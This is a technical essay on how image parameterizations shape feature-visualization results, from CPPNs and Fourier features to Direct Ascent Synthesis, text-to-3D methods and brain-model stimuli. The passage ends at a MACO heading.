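The first step of Lucid's CPPN is simple enough to work out. Since the output weights are zero, changing a hidden weight has no effect on the image, and only the 147 output variables move. If h_j(p) is the j-th number that the last hidden layer produces at pixel p, the entry for two pixels in the same colour channel is

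(1/16)(1 + Σ h_j(p) h_j(q)), summed over j = 1 to 48,

where 1/16 is the square of the sigmoid's slope at mid-grey. Between different colour channels it is zero. Each channel can therefore change only by a mixture of 49 patterns, one uniform and 48 from the hidden layer. With random weights these patterns are very smooth. An estimate that treats the layers as very wide gives them about one cycle across the image. Even if g consists mostly of fine noise, the step contains almost none of it. The same is true under Adam, which changes the same 147 variables, only by different amounts.

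After this step the hidden weights also begin to move. To see what they do, take a row of pixels with coordinate s and suppose that a single weight w gives it the pattern arctan(ws). If w is small, the pattern is a gentle ramp; if w is large, it is an edge in the middle of the row. Its derivative with respect to w is

s/(1 + w²s²),

which is greatest at s = 1/w, where it equals 1/(2w). At w = 1 the greatest effect is about 64 pixels from the centre and has a size of 0.5. At w = 10 it is 6 pixels from the centre and has a size of 0.05. As the edge sharpens, the weight affects a narrower strip of the image, and affects it less. For the same gradient at one pixel at the peak, plain ascent changes that pixel 100 times more slowly at w = 10 than at w = 1, because JJᵀ contains the square of the derivative. Adam changes it 10 times more slowly.

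An edge about one pixel wide would need w to be about 64, but 512 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.005 can move a weight by only about 2.6. Sharp edges therefore depend on several layers. Their slopes multiply, so a factor of 1.7 in each of eight layers gives a total of about 70. This is consistent with *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, which reports that the main shapes appear early in optimization and the detail later, and that deeper CPPNs draw finer detail than shallow ones.

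A CPPN with fewer weights than the image has pixel values also constrains how the image can change. At any step, 8,451 weights can move the image in at most 8,451 independent directions out of 150,528. If the image gradient g has no component along any of them, the weight gradient Jᵀg is zero and the search stops, even though changing the pixels directly would still raise the activation. This cannot happen with an invertible linear change of variables.

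The smoothness does not come from the small number of weights. A CPPN of the same design with 104 sums per layer would have 153,091 variables, more than the image itself, but its starting patterns would be about as smooth, and it would still begin with coarse shapes.

### Coordinate networks and low frequencies

Researchers outside feature visualization train similar networks to reproduce a given image, and now usually call them implicit neural representations. According to *Image Modeling* (2026), a network trained on a noisy picture reproduces its underlying structure first and fits the noise poorly. This tendency to fit low frequencies first is called spectral bias.

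In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the high ones had up to ten times the amplitude. They also randomly changed the weights of a trained network, and the high frequencies deteriorated most. They interpret this to mean that fine detail requires many precisely coordinated weights, so only a small part of the space of possible weights produces it.

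The matrix JJᵀ explains the order of learning. Its average over random starting weights is called the neural tangent kernel, and in very wide networks it hardly changes during training. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that training then splits into separate directions, the kernel's eigenfunctions, each learned at a speed set by its eigenvalue λ. After t steps of gradient descent on squared error with learning rate η, the error in each direction is roughly e^(−ηλt) times its initial value. A pattern with a hundredth of the eigenvalue therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to learn. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) show in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* that the eigenvalues of ordinary coordinate networks fall so quickly with frequency that the finest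 detail practically never appears.

Their remedy is to replace the coordinates v = (x, y) with many waves,

a_j cos(2πb_j·v) and a_j sin(2πb_j·v),

where b_j sets the frequency and direction of each wave and a_j its strength. Stanley had already tried something similar in 2007, when he fed sin(10x) and sin(10y) into a CPPN and got motifs that repeated with variations. Tancik and colleagues trained networks on a quarter of an image's pixels and tested them on the rest. With 256 randomly chosen waves, the average accuracy on photographs rose from 19.3 to 25.6 decibels, which corresponds to about a quarter of the squared error. On images of text, where sharp edges matter more, it rose from 18.4 to 30.5 decibels.

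These inputs also connect CPPNs with the scaled Fourier basis. In a network with no hidden layers, each colour before the sigmoid is simply a weighted sum of the input waves, and the entry of JJᵀ for two pixels separated by d is

Σ a_j² cos(2πb_j·d).

If the inputs include every wave on the pixel grid and a_j falls as 1/f, this is the scaled Fourier basis, with the same squared factor in its preconditioner. Hidden layers add waves that are not among the inputs and make the kernel change during optimization. In a one-dimensional test, Tancik and colleagues scaled the inputs by 1/f^p and trained networks on 32 samples of a random signal with a 1/f spectrum. Networks with lower values of p fitted the samples better, but error at points between the samples was lowest at p = 1, which is also Lucid's default decay power.

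The theory applies only loosely to Lucid's CPPN. It describes very wide networks trained with plain gradient descent, whereas this network has 24 sums per layer and uses Adam. Most of the experiments used ReLU, an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero, and *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) argues that the bias depends on the activation function. Feature visualization also has no fixed target image for the network to approach.

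In *Implicit Inversion turns CLIP into a Decoder*, D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2025) generate images from text with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They optimize a coordinate network that assigns different frequencies to different layers to make the image develop from coarse to fine. They also use a specially prepared starting point and an extra loss term, so the quality of their images can't be attributed to the parameterization alone.

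### Fourier-CPPNs

Tesfaldet, Snelgrove and Vazquez (2019), in *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis*, put the waves at the output instead of the input. They found the images of ordinary CPPNs too smooth and blamed the smooth activation functions. Their network, which otherwise follows Lucid's, returns a grid of 10 by 10 Fourier coefficients for each pixel and colour. The value at pixel (x, y) is the real part of

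(1/10) Σ F[k,l] e^(2πi(kx + ly)/10), summed over k and l from 0 to 9,

where the coefficients F[k,l] can differ from pixel to pixel. If they are the same throughout a region, the region fills with a texture that repeats every ten pixels. If they change gradually, one texture blends into another. A network that is good only at smooth variation can thus still draw fur or gravel. An ordinary CPPN corresponds to a grid with a single coefficient, for which a constant output means a flat patch of colour.

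Tesfaldet and colleagues tested both networks on reconstructing photographs, measuring the error in the activations of a VGG classifier. The Fourier-CPPN had an average error of 107,000, compared with 160,000 for the ordinary CPPN. It also imitated textures better, although some regions showed obvious ten-pixel tiles. Part of its advantage may come from its size rather than its design, because it has at least 300 outputs per pixel instead of three, and therefore at least 23,000 variables.

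### What a missing detail means

The reconstruction test helps interpret CPPN images because the target image is known. The ordinary CPPN lost the texture of a cat's fur and failed to draw part of a honeycomb, although both were in the target and omitting them increased the error. So if a CPPN image made for some unit shows an animal with smooth skin, it would be wrong to conclude that the unit ignores fur.

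Mordvintsev and colleagues write that the number of layers and channels, the activation function and the normalization all strongly affect how the images look. They compare the results to paintings made with light and present them mainly as an artistic possibility. Snelgrove and Tesfaldet (2018), in *Interactive CPPNs in GLSL*, also treat the architecture as a way to choose a style, because it determines which images are easy to represent. *Assessing aesthetics of generated abstract images using correlation structure* (2021) obtained different styles without optimizing for an objective, by varying the layer widths and other settings of CPPNs with random weights. It produced 35,280 images from 882 architectures.

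An experimenter can check which features come from the unit rather than the CPPN by repeating the run with several network depths and activation functions. A shape that appears in every run is more likely to come from the unit. Fine texture such as fur needs a different test, because all the networks might omit it. The experimenter can use the finished image as the starting point for a second run in the scaled Fourier basis, with random transformations to discourage noise. If fur appears and the activation rises, the CPPN was the limitation. If the activation was already as high as in Fourier images made from scratch, the unit can respond strongly without the missing detail, though it may still respond to it.

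CPPNs have a clearer advantage for studying a whole family of images. *Learning invariance manifolds of visual sensory neurons* (Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues, 2022) looks for a continuous range of images that all excite a neuron equally, and its published code uses a CPPN. The paper tests the method on simulated neurons and on a network fitted to recordings from macaque visual cortex. A follow-up, *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex* (Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues, 2025), compares neurons by aligning their families of images. Coordinate inputs make this convenient, because shifting, rotating or stretching the coordinates moves a whole family to another neuron's part of the visual field without retraining the network that draws it.

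## Shared, transparent and three-dimensional parameterizations

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* describes several unusual parameterizations, including CPPNs. The other examples share variables between several images, apply the scaled Fourier basis to style transfer, add transparency to an image, or paint the surface of a 3D object. Shared variables and transparency help interpret a network, while style transfer and painted objects are mainly used for art.

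### Frames that share variables

To study how two units interact, a researcher can optimize a series of frames whose objective shifts gradually from one unit to the other. In a series of five, the first frame might maximize only the first unit, and the second might weight the first unit at 0.75 and the other at 0.25. But each frame starts from its own noise, so an eye may appear at the top left of one frame and the bottom right of the next. These differences in layout hide the smaller differences caused by the changing objective.

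Mordvintsev and colleagues therefore build frame i as

Pᵢ = σ(uᵢ + s),

where uᵢ belongs to that frame alone, all frames share s, and σ is the sigmoid. The shared part usually has a lower resolution, so it affects the layout more than the fine detail. Since uᵢ can produce any image by itself, every set of frames is still possible. The effect is on the basins of attraction: those in which the frames line up become larger.

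Their toy example replaces the frames with two numbers, x and y, each optimized to minimize L(z) = (z² − 1)², which has equally good minima at 1 and −1. Under ordinary gradient descent, each number moves to the minimum on its own side of zero, so from random starts x and y end with the same sign half of the time.

Now let x = u + s and y = v + s, and run gradient descent on u, v and s. The slope of L is L′(z) = 4z³ − 4z. The gradient for s is the sum of both slopes, so x and y move at the rates

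−2L′(x) − L′(y) for x, and

−L′(x) − 2L′(y) for y.

Suppose x starts at 0.3 and y at −0.1, where the slopes are −1.092 and 0.396. On its own, y would fall towards −1. With the shared variable, y changes at a rate of 1.092 − 0.792 = 0.3, so it rises, crosses zero and ends at 1 together with x.

The size of the effect is easier to see in the average m = (x + y)/2 and half the difference, d = (x − y)/2. Their rates are

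12m(1 − m² − 3d²) for m, and

4d(1 − d² − 3m²) for d.

The signs match at the end if m outgrows d and differ if d outgrows m. Without the shared variable, both rates would begin with a factor of 4, so sharing triples the rate for the average and leaves the rate for the difference unchanged. In numerical solutions, about 60 percent of starting points spread evenly between −1 and 1 lead to matching signs. Between −0.1 and 0.1, about 97 percent do, because m has more time to outgrow d. Feature visualization also starts from faint noise, which suits this method.

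With n frames, plain gradient ascent changes what the frames have in common n + 1 times as fast as it changes their differences. Under Adam the ratio is closer to 2 for any n, because the shared parameters s and each frame's own parameters uᵢ both move by about the learning rate at each step.

Mordvintsev and colleagues combined the shared variables with a penalty on differences between neighbouring frames, so the published animation does not show the effect of the shared variables alone. If a swirl in one frame becomes an eye at the same place in the next, the shared variables may have caused the alignment, so it is not evidence that the two units respond to related patterns.

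### Style transfer without VGG

In style transfer the change of variables is meant to make optimization easier. The objective has two parts. For content, the activations should match those of one picture position by position. For style, the image should match another picture's Gram matrix, which holds for each pair of channels i and j the sum

G(i,j) = Σ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p), over all positions p.

The sum discards position, so a brushstroke counts equally wherever it lies.

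Mordvintsev and colleagues got appealing results on GoogLeNet with scaled Fourier variables. When they went back to pixels but kept the random transformations, the result was visibly worse, so the transformations do not explain the whole improvement. However, they also switched off colour decorrelation, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the Fourier scaling.

They mention two older explanations for VGG's advantage, which are that its large size preserves information other networks discard and that other networks shrink the image more aggressively. They themselves suspect that checkerboard patterns in the gradient get in the way. This fits the result, but they don't test it. The Fourier basis slows every fine wave, whether or not it belongs to a checkerboard, so it would help with any kind of fine noise. A direct test would keep pixels as the variables and remove from the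 gradient only the waves that strides produce, such as those that repeat every two, four or eight pixels. If the hypothesis is right, GoogLeNet should then do about as well on pixels as it does in the Fourier basis.

Others have since looked for the cause in the features themselves. Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, connected VGG's success to robust features, which tiny changes to an image cannot easily disturb. *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (2021) objects that VGG gives comparable results even with random weights, so the advantage should come from the architecture rather than training. It attributes other networks' worse results to residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and reports better results from several networks after smoothing their activations. But GoogLeNet has no residual connections, so they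 cannot be why it did badly on pixels, and there may well be more than one cause.

### An opacity channel

Activating a single unit does not require the whole image, but an ordinary visualization gives no sign of which parts matter. Mordvintsev and colleagues add a fourth number to each pixel, its opacity a, between 0 and 1. The network still needs a flat picture, so the program lays the image over a background B:

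O = aI + (1 − a)B.

An image with transparency is optimized over a new random background at every step, so transparency means that the area could contain anything. If the background were always black, a transparent area would just be a black one. Photographs and several kinds of noise worked about equally well as backgrounds, so smooth noise was used. Backgrounds optimized to lower the activation were no better and seemed to make the area around the object opaque as well.

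Left to itself, the optimizer makes every pixel opaque, since this gives it full control of the input. The new objective is therefore

J × (1 − mean opacity),

where J is the old one. Write ā for the mean opacity and N for the number of pixels. The derivative with respect to the opacity of pixel p is

(1 − ā) ∂J/∂aₚ − J/N,

so the pixel becomes more opaque only if

∂J/∂aₚ > J / (N(1 − ā)).

Increasing a pixel's opacity improves the objective only if it raises the activation J at a rate above a threshold, which increases with the image's mean opacity. The threshold is 1.25 J/N at a mean opacity of 0.2 and 10 J/N at 0.9. Areas that contribute little to the unit's activation fall below the threshold and fade. The formula requires a positive J. Activations taken before a ReLU can be negative, in which case the second term rewards opacity instead of penalizing it.

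The final opacity is not an absolute measure of importance, however. Suppose that the unit responds to a patch covering a share q of the image, and that J is proportional to the patch's opacity c. The rest of the image becomes transparent, which leaves

c(1 − qc)

to maximize. If the patch covers a fifth of the image, it ends fully opaque. If it covers four fifths, the best value of c is 0.625, and if it covers everything, 0.5. A half-transparent image can therefore mean that the whole image matters. This is likely with a channel objective, which fills the image with copies of the same pattern, so transparency is more informative for single units. (MACO, a method from 2023, obtains its transparency map from gradients instead.)

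An opaque area may also raise the average activation by covering backgrounds that would inhibit the unit, even when the area itself excites nothing. The picture does not show this effect.

### Painting a 3D object

A 3D model usually consists of a mesh of triangles and a texture, a flat image that holds its surface colours. A UV map assigns each triangle corner to a point in the texture. The simplest way to decorate the object is to optimize a flat image and use it as the texture, but the UV map cuts the surface into patches, then rotates and stretches them by different amounts. Patterns therefore break off at the cuts and vary in direction and size over the object.

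Mordvintsev and colleagues optimize the texture through pictures of the object instead. The mesh stays fixed, and at each step the program

1. places a camera at random, pointing at the object's centre, and renders the view;
2. computes the gradient of the objective for each pixel of the view;
3. looks up where in the texture each of those pixels came from, and passes the gradient back to that point.

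A seam lies at the edge of a patch in the texture, but in most views it runs through the middle of the visible surface. The classifier receives the colours on both sides together, so the gradient favours patterns that continue across the seam. Pattern size also depends on how the surface appears on screen. Suppose two triangles each appear 20 pixels wide on screen, but the first covers 40 pixels of the texture and the second covers 10. If an ordinary flat image were used as the texture, a spot 10 pixels wide in it would appear 5 pixels wide on the first triangle and 20 on the second. If the unit responds most strongly to spots 10 pixels wide on screen, optimizing through the renderer makes them 20 texture pixels wide on the first triangle and 5 on the second, so they appear the same size on screen.

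The texture uses Fourier variables, although the case for them is weaker here. Neighbouring points in the texture can belong to distant parts of the object, so the 1/f spectrum of photographs may not hold across the seams between patches. Changing a low-frequency component to improve one patch also alters unrelated ones, which the optimizer then has to correct in later views.

Style transfer works on the same textures. The content image is a view of the object with its original texture, so landmarks survive. With Van Gogh's *Starry Night* as the style, for example, a rabbit's eyes become star-like swirls. At first, the optimization favoured fitting every element of the painting, including the stars, into each view. Mordvintsev and colleagues got more pleasing results by averaging the Gram matrices over recent views and matching the average to the painting's. They had one of the rabbits 3D-printed.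 Hollein (2022) describes this method in *StyleMesh* as a bridge between image style transfer and texture mapping, but finds it hard to apply to whole rooms.

We can learn little about the classifier from these objects, because its response to the shape is mixed with its response to the texture. Rendering is more useful for interpretation when only one property varies. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, fixed the shape and texture of 30 objects, mostly vehicles, and varied only their pose, which takes six numbers, three for rotation and three for position. Inception-v3 recognized the objects 83 percent of the time in ordinary views, but it recognized the median object in only 3 percent of random poses. Some of these poses put the object far from the camera, where it appears small, but a rotation of about 8 degrees could also be enough to cause an error. Because only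 the pose varied, the mistakes must come from the viewpoint, whereas an error produced by a free texture could come from almost any pattern.

### From textures to whole scenes

The line of work that grew most from these examples uses a renderer to create objects from text. In *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*, Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021) name the 2018 article as the closest earlier work. That article optimized only the texture of a given shape, while they optimize the shape too. They do this by adjusting the weights of a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that takes a point in space and returns its colour and density, much like a CPPN with a third coordinate. A renderer adds up colour and density along each pixel's line of sight, and CLIP scores how well the view matches a caption. The camera moves around the object between steps. When it covered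 only a narrow range of angles, the result tended to be a flat billboard.

Jain and colleagues also adopted the random backgrounds and the reward for transparency, and measured their effect. After each run, they tested whether a different CLIP model from the one used for optimization matched a new view to the right caption. At one stage of their tests, it did so for 25.8 percent of objects. The figure was 23.7 percent after they added a reward for transparency, and 44.1 percent after they added random backgrounds as well. Without the backgrounds, the scene stayed diffuse.

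The multiplied objective of 2018 did less well. With random backgrounds but no reward for transparency, the success rate was 35.3 percent, and multiplying the score by the mean transparency gave 34.6 percent. Capping the transparency reward once 88 percent of the light passed through raised the multiplied objective's success rate to 62.1 percent. An additive reward with the same cap did equally well and was more stable. The test used 3D scenes and captions, but the cap would be easy to try on flat images of single units.

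Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, replaced CLIP with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. They present the 3D scene explicitly as a differentiable image parameterization. Each step renders a view x from a random angle, adds random noise ε to it, and asks the diffusion model for its estimate ε̂ of that noise, given the caption. The gradient for the scene's variables θ is the average of

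w(t) (ε̂ − ε) ∂x/∂θ,

where w(t) is a weight that depends on the noise level t. The difference ε̂ − ε gives the direction in which to change the image, and the last factor carries it back through the renderer, as in the texture method. A scene takes 15,000 steps, or about an hour and a half on four of Google's AI chips.

A generated 3D object can look right in coloured images without having the right shape. When Poole and colleagues combined the older CLIP objective with their own scene representation, the coloured views matched their captions well, but with the colour removed only about 1 percent of the shapes did. Optimization had produced the objects' appearance by colouring surfaces of the wrong shape. DreamFusion reached 58.5 percent, partly because it sometimes renders the scene without colour during optimization, so the shape itself has to match the caption. In another comparison,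 the simplest version of the method scored highest on coloured views but produced a bulldog with several heads. Many scenes look the same from the tested angles, and the objective does not distinguish between them. The 2018 textures avoid this problem because the mesh is given.

Poole and colleagues report that their objective tends to produce oversaturated, overly smooth results that vary little between runs. *Diffusing Differentiable Representations* addresses this by drawing samples from the diffusion model in the space of the scene's variables instead of seeking the most probable scene, and reports better quality and diversity. Other papers still refine the original procedure. One of them, *Harnessing the Power of Training-Free Techniques in Text-to-2D Generation for Text-to-3D Generation* (2025), notes that both the diffusion model and the 3D representation can be swapped for others.

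## Building the image from several resolutions

Low-resolution variables can shape the layout of a single image as well as a series of frames. The program keeps several pictures of different sizes, enlarges each to full size and adds them together, so a single number in a very small picture affects a large part of the image. The optimizer adjusts all the pictures at every step, whereas DeepDream worked through its sizes one after another.

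Jonathan Whitaker had already put this idea into a software library, *ImStack*, which by default uses layers 32, 64 and 128 pixels wide. According to its PyPI page, optimizing pixels is often slow and noisy because each pixel affects so little of the image, and low-resolution layers add variables that each affect a larger area.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, use one component for every width from 1 to 224 pixels. If P_r is the component with r by r pixels, the image is

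x = ½ + ½ tanh(u), with u = Σ enlarge(P_r), summed over r = 1 to 224.

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so ½ + ½ tanh(u) lies between 0 and 1. This expression equals the sigmoid of 2u, so it limits pixel values in the same way as the sigmoid in Lucid. The components contain about 11.3 million numbers, 75 times as many as a colour image 224 pixels wide. The largest component could produce any such image by itself, so the sum can still be a noisy image.

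The objective measures how well the image matches a caption, according to CLIP models. A run takes 100 steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.2. At each step, the program makes 32 copies of the image, shifts each one randomly by up to 56 pixels, adds pixel noise and averages the gradients. The shifts are much larger than those in *Feature Visualization*, and averaging also suppresses fine noise. If the shifts reverse an artifact's gradient at random, averaging over 32 copies typically reduces that gradient to about 18 percent of its size.

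To show that the design matters, Fort and Whitaker present pictures made with parts of the method switched off. This ablation is purely visual, with no score, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the components and how much from the random transformations.

### The preconditioner hidden in the sum

Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that no theory explains why the method works so well, but the chain rule accounts for part of its success. The calculation below is approximate because it assumes that enlarging a component preserves the amplitude of every wave in it.

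Let U_r be the matrix that enlarges component r to 224 by 224 pixels. The image before tanh is u = Σ U_r P_r, so plain gradient ascent moves u along Σ U_rU_rᵀ times its gradient. Consider a wave with k cycles across the width. A component can hold it only if r is above 2k, because each cycle needs at least two pixels. Enlarging the component spreads the wave over (224/r)² times as many pixels at the same amplitude. The length of the wave as a vector, which is the square root of its summed squares, therefore grows by a factor of 224/r. U_rU_rᵀ contains the square of this factor, so the whole sum multiplies the wave's gradient by

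Σ (224/r)², summed over r from 2k + 1 to 224.

| Cycles across the image | Components that can hold the wave | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 222 | 19,600 |
| 10 | 204 | 2,200 |
| 50 | 124 | 280 |
| 100 | 24 | 27 |

Coarse waves benefit because more components can hold them and because the smallest components have the largest effect. The multiplier falls roughly as 1/k at low frequencies and faster near the limit of the pixel grid. Between 10 and 50 cycles it drops by a factor of 8, whereas 1/k would give a factor of 5.

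The 1/k slope resembles that of Adam's steps in the scaled Fourier basis, but Direct Ascent Synthesis gets it from plain gradient descent. A wave with a gradient ten times stronger therefore still moves ten times as far, which it would not do under Adam.

The slope depends on which widths the program includes. The formula in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* includes every width. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) also state that they include all sizes from 1×1 to 224×224 in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, an earlier paper on adversarial robustness that used the same decomposition. If each width were instead double the previous one, the smallest component able to represent a wave would dominate the sum, and the multiplier would fall in steps, roughly as 1/k². With widths of 7, 14, 28, 56, 112 and 224 pixels, for example, the multiplier is 85 at 10 cycles and 5 at 50. Because "multiple resolutions"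 can describe quite different preconditioners, anyone reusing the method should check the list of widths in the code.

Other details change the numbers less. Fort and Lakshminarayanan enlarge the components with bicubic interpolation, which weakens waves close to a component's own limit and adds faint, finer copies of them. Fort and Whitaker use a canvas 336 pixels wide. If the program enlarges the components to fill it, every multiplier grows by a factor of 2.25, so the ratios between waves stay the same.

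### What a natural spectrum shows

Fort and Whitaker report that the power spectra of their images fall as 1/f², as in photographs, and take this as a sign that the images are natural. But the spectrum alone is weak evidence that CLIP has learned the statistics of photographs, because the components would produce nearly the same slope from pure noise. If the gradient has a flat spectrum, the magnitudes in each step fall roughly as 1/k after multiplication, so the power falls roughly as 1/k². The calculation gives an average exponent of −2.2 between 1 and 56 cycles.

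The same objection applies to Fort and Lakshminarayanan's observation in the 2024 paper that the pixel values in component r are roughly proportional to 1/r. Each pixel of that component covers about (224/r)² image pixels, and its gradient is roughly the sum of their gradients. Independent noise in n pixels adds up to √n times the noise in one, so the noise in this sum is about 224/r times the noise in a single image pixel. White noise would therefore also lead to pixel values that fall as 1/r.

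To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could record the gradient with respect to u at each step, before the program distributes it among the components, and add up these gradients over the run. If the total has a flat spectrum, the slope comes from the components, but if its power falls with frequency, the CLIP models contribute to the slope. The experimenter could also repeat the run with each width double the previous one. For a flat gradient, the power should then fall roughly as 1/f⁴. Images that kept their 1/f² spectrum would be much better evidence that the models determine it.

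Whether an image is recognizable depends mostly on its phases, and the components do not favour any particular phase. Fort and Lakshminarayanan generated images for eight classes by optimizing against seven classifiers at once, and Gemini Advanced and GPT-4 correctly identified what all eight showed. The classifiers must have supplied that content, whatever produced the spectrum.

D'Orazio and colleagues made a larger comparison with 10,000 captions. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a classifier's activations on generated images with those on photographs. A lower distance means a closer match. Direct Ascent Synthesis scored 161.8 with one CLIP model and 121.6 with an ensemble of three. An earlier method that optimizes pixels directly scored 140.1, so the sum of components did worse than pixels when it used a single CLIP model. It did slightly better on the Inception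 Score, which rewards clear and varied content, scoring 5.7 against 4.8.

D'Orazio and colleagues' coordinate network reached 72.5. It still reached 92.7 when they started it from random weights and removed two other aids that draw on real photographs. Those aids are therefore less likely to explain its whole advantage, although its random transformations also differ from those of Direct Ascent Synthesis.

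In a test on 1,000 captions, removing the schedule that starts by favouring the network's coarse layers increased the distance from 107.1 to 185.1, and stripes appeared early in the run. Also removing a step that aligns the caption's representation with those of images brought the distance back down to 111.3. The benefit of going from coarse to fine therefore depends heavily on the rest of the method.

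### Comparing words with pictures inside a model

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, January 2026) used the decomposition to study Gemma 3 4B, a language model that also accepts images. An encoder converts patches of the image into vectors, which pass through the same layers as the words. Earlier research had found that words and pictures of the same thing have similar representations only in the middle and late layers. The paper tested this finding by turning the representations of words into images.

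They took the activations for a word such as "Jupiter" at a chosen layer and subtracted the average for 100 other words to get a vector for the word. They then optimized an image until its activations at that layer, minus those of a plain grey image, pointed in a similar direction to that vector. They asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the optimization, what the image showed. If GPT-5 recognizes Jupiter, the word's vector must have contained usable visual information.

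The images are 448 pixels wide, and the components have widths of 448, 428, 408 and so on down to 8 pixels. Each run takes 600 steps of gradient descent with momentum, on eight randomly shifted and noisy copies of the image. The gaps between widths matter most at the lowest resolutions. By the same approximate calculation, waves with up to 3 cycles across the image have a multiplier of about 3,600, compared with about 490 for waves with 4 to 13 cycles. The setting therefore favours a few very large shapes.

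Wybitul and colleagues tried more than 100 concepts at seven layers. When they told GPT-5 the category, for example by asking which animal an image showed, it recognized more than half of the animals at the first layer, about half of the activities, 70 percent of the seasons and 30 percent of the celebrities. The figure for seasons is the least impressive, because a random guess among the four would be right a quarter of the time. Without the hint, GPT-5 reliably recognized only animals, at about 45 percent. Even with the hint, it failed to recognize famous people and nationalities at almost every layer.

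Many of the images contained written words rather than a picture of the concept. The written words still show a link between text and images, but not necessarily between a word and the appearance of the thing it names.

At layers 15 and 20, recognition fell to nearly zero. A separate test with photographs suggests that the objective caused this, rather than the parameterization. In Gemma's middle layers, the vectors for "apple" and "orange" were more similar to the representation of white noise than to those of photographs of either fruit. Maximizing similarity in these layers therefore leads away from photographs, and a bias toward coarse waves cannot correct this. InternVL 3 8B, another model of this type, had no such anomaly, and its animal images remained recognizable in the middle layers.

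A recognizable image is good evidence of alignment, but a failure may only mean that the optimizer did not find the right image. Wybitul and colleagues also note that their restrictions may sometimes be too strong and hide alignment that takes another visual form. GPT-5 recognized many images that people would not easily recognize. The study shows that the parameterization can work for this purpose, but it did not test whether the components work better than pixels or Fourier variables.

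### A model of the brain on a 64 by 64 grid

A program can leave out fine waves instead of making them change slowly. Bladon and Bent did this with TRIBE v2, which predicts brain activity at about 20,000 points on the cortex from the activations of the video model V-JEPA 2. They optimized a still image and fed it in as a video of identical frames.

The image is 256 pixels wide, but its variables are Fourier coefficients on a 64×64 grid, and the coefficients of all finer waves are set to zero. Before the sigmoid, the finest stripes therefore repeat every eight pixels. A grey image needs 4,224 numbers instead of 65,536 pixel values. Unlike the sum of components, this parameterization limits which images can be represented, although the sigmoid can still add some finer detail.

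The objective is the average predicted activity in a target region minus the average over the rest of the cortex. Without the second term, images tended to excite many regions at once. Bladon and Bent made five runs from random starts for each of seven regions. The main runs were in greyscale and all used the same settings. Predicted activity is in standardized units, where zero is the average response.

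| Region | Known to respond to | What the images contain | Highest predicted activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small oriented edges | Dense small edges and swirls | 0.155 |
| V2 | Contours and textures | Much the same, with more junctions | 0.138 |
| V3 | Contours and textures | Larger patterns | 0.179 |
| V4 | Curves, parts of shapes, colour | Curves two to three times the scale of V1's patterns | 0.292 |
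| MT | Motion | Radial or diagonal streaks | 0.490 |
| Fusiform face area | Faces | Eyes, noses, mouths and jaws | 0.339 |
| Parahippocampal place area | Scenes and buildings | Parallel straight lines | 0.266 |

Because the settings were identical, the differences between regions must come from the model, not the parameterization. The face parts and the increase in scale from V1 to V4 match what neuroscientists know about these regions. The lines for the place area are harder to interpret, and Bladon and Bent do not call them scenes. The regions also overlap. The best image for V2 had a slightly higher predicted effect on V1 than on V2, and the best image for V3 had a clearly higher predicted effect on V4 than on V3.

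Along with the coarse grid, a penalty in the objective guarded against fine texture. The penalty was 0.001 times the sum of the squared Fourier variables, and 0.001 was the smallest weight at which Bladon and Bent saw unwanted texture fade without harm to the coarse structure. The penalty's effect depends on how the variables are scaled. If the program multiplied them by 1/f before drawing the image, a fine wave would need larger variables than a coarse wave of the same strength and would be penalized much more. The published description contains no such factor. Without it, the penalty treats all frequencies equally and limits the overall contrast before the sigmoid, so texture fades first only if it contributes less to the objective.

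### Coarse starts and colour

Bladon and Bent also tested how the starting resolution affects images for the face area. They measured selectivity as the predicted activity of the face area divided by the average for the other six regions. Starting at the full 256×256 grid gave a ratio of 3.59. Starting at 64×64 and then moving to 128×128 and 256×256 gave 13.33. They suggest that starting at a low resolution lets the optimizer settle on a global structure before fine waves become available.

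The ratio is a poor measure of this effect because positive and negative values for the other regions can nearly cancel. For the best grey image in the main experiment, those six values average 0.006, which makes the ratio about 55. If the place area's value had been −0.100 instead of −0.147, the ratio would have been about 24 with the same face area response. A rise in the ratio from 3.59 to 13.33 could therefore reflect a small change in the other regions. With grey images, moving through the three resolutions was not clearly better than staying at 64×64.

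Grey and colour images for the face area reached predicted activities of 0.339 and 0.343, a difference too small to favour either version. The colour image had a pink and teal tint and more fine texture over the face. Bladon and Bent attribute this to the threefold increase in variables, which gives the optimizer more ways to raise the activity without improving the face. Colour let the three channels contain different patterns but added no finer waves, because both images used the same grid. The texture appeared even though the colour image used decorrelated colours.

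A photograph of a real face scored 0.080, a line drawing of a face 0.039 and random noise −0.020. The optimized image scored about four times as high as the photograph. This fits a familiar pattern in which optimization finds stimuli more extreme than natural ones, but the comparison rests on one photograph and one drawing. The study did not show the images to people in a scanner, so the scores are the model's predictions, not measured brain responses.

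The sample of optimized images is also small, with five runs per region, and Bladon and Bent did no significance tests on them. In the published grid of images, they replaced one of the five faces with the clearest face their program had ever produced. That image did not have the highest predicted activity in its column. They recommend choosing representative images by eye from several runs rather than by highest score.

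## MACO: fixed magnitudes, optimized phases

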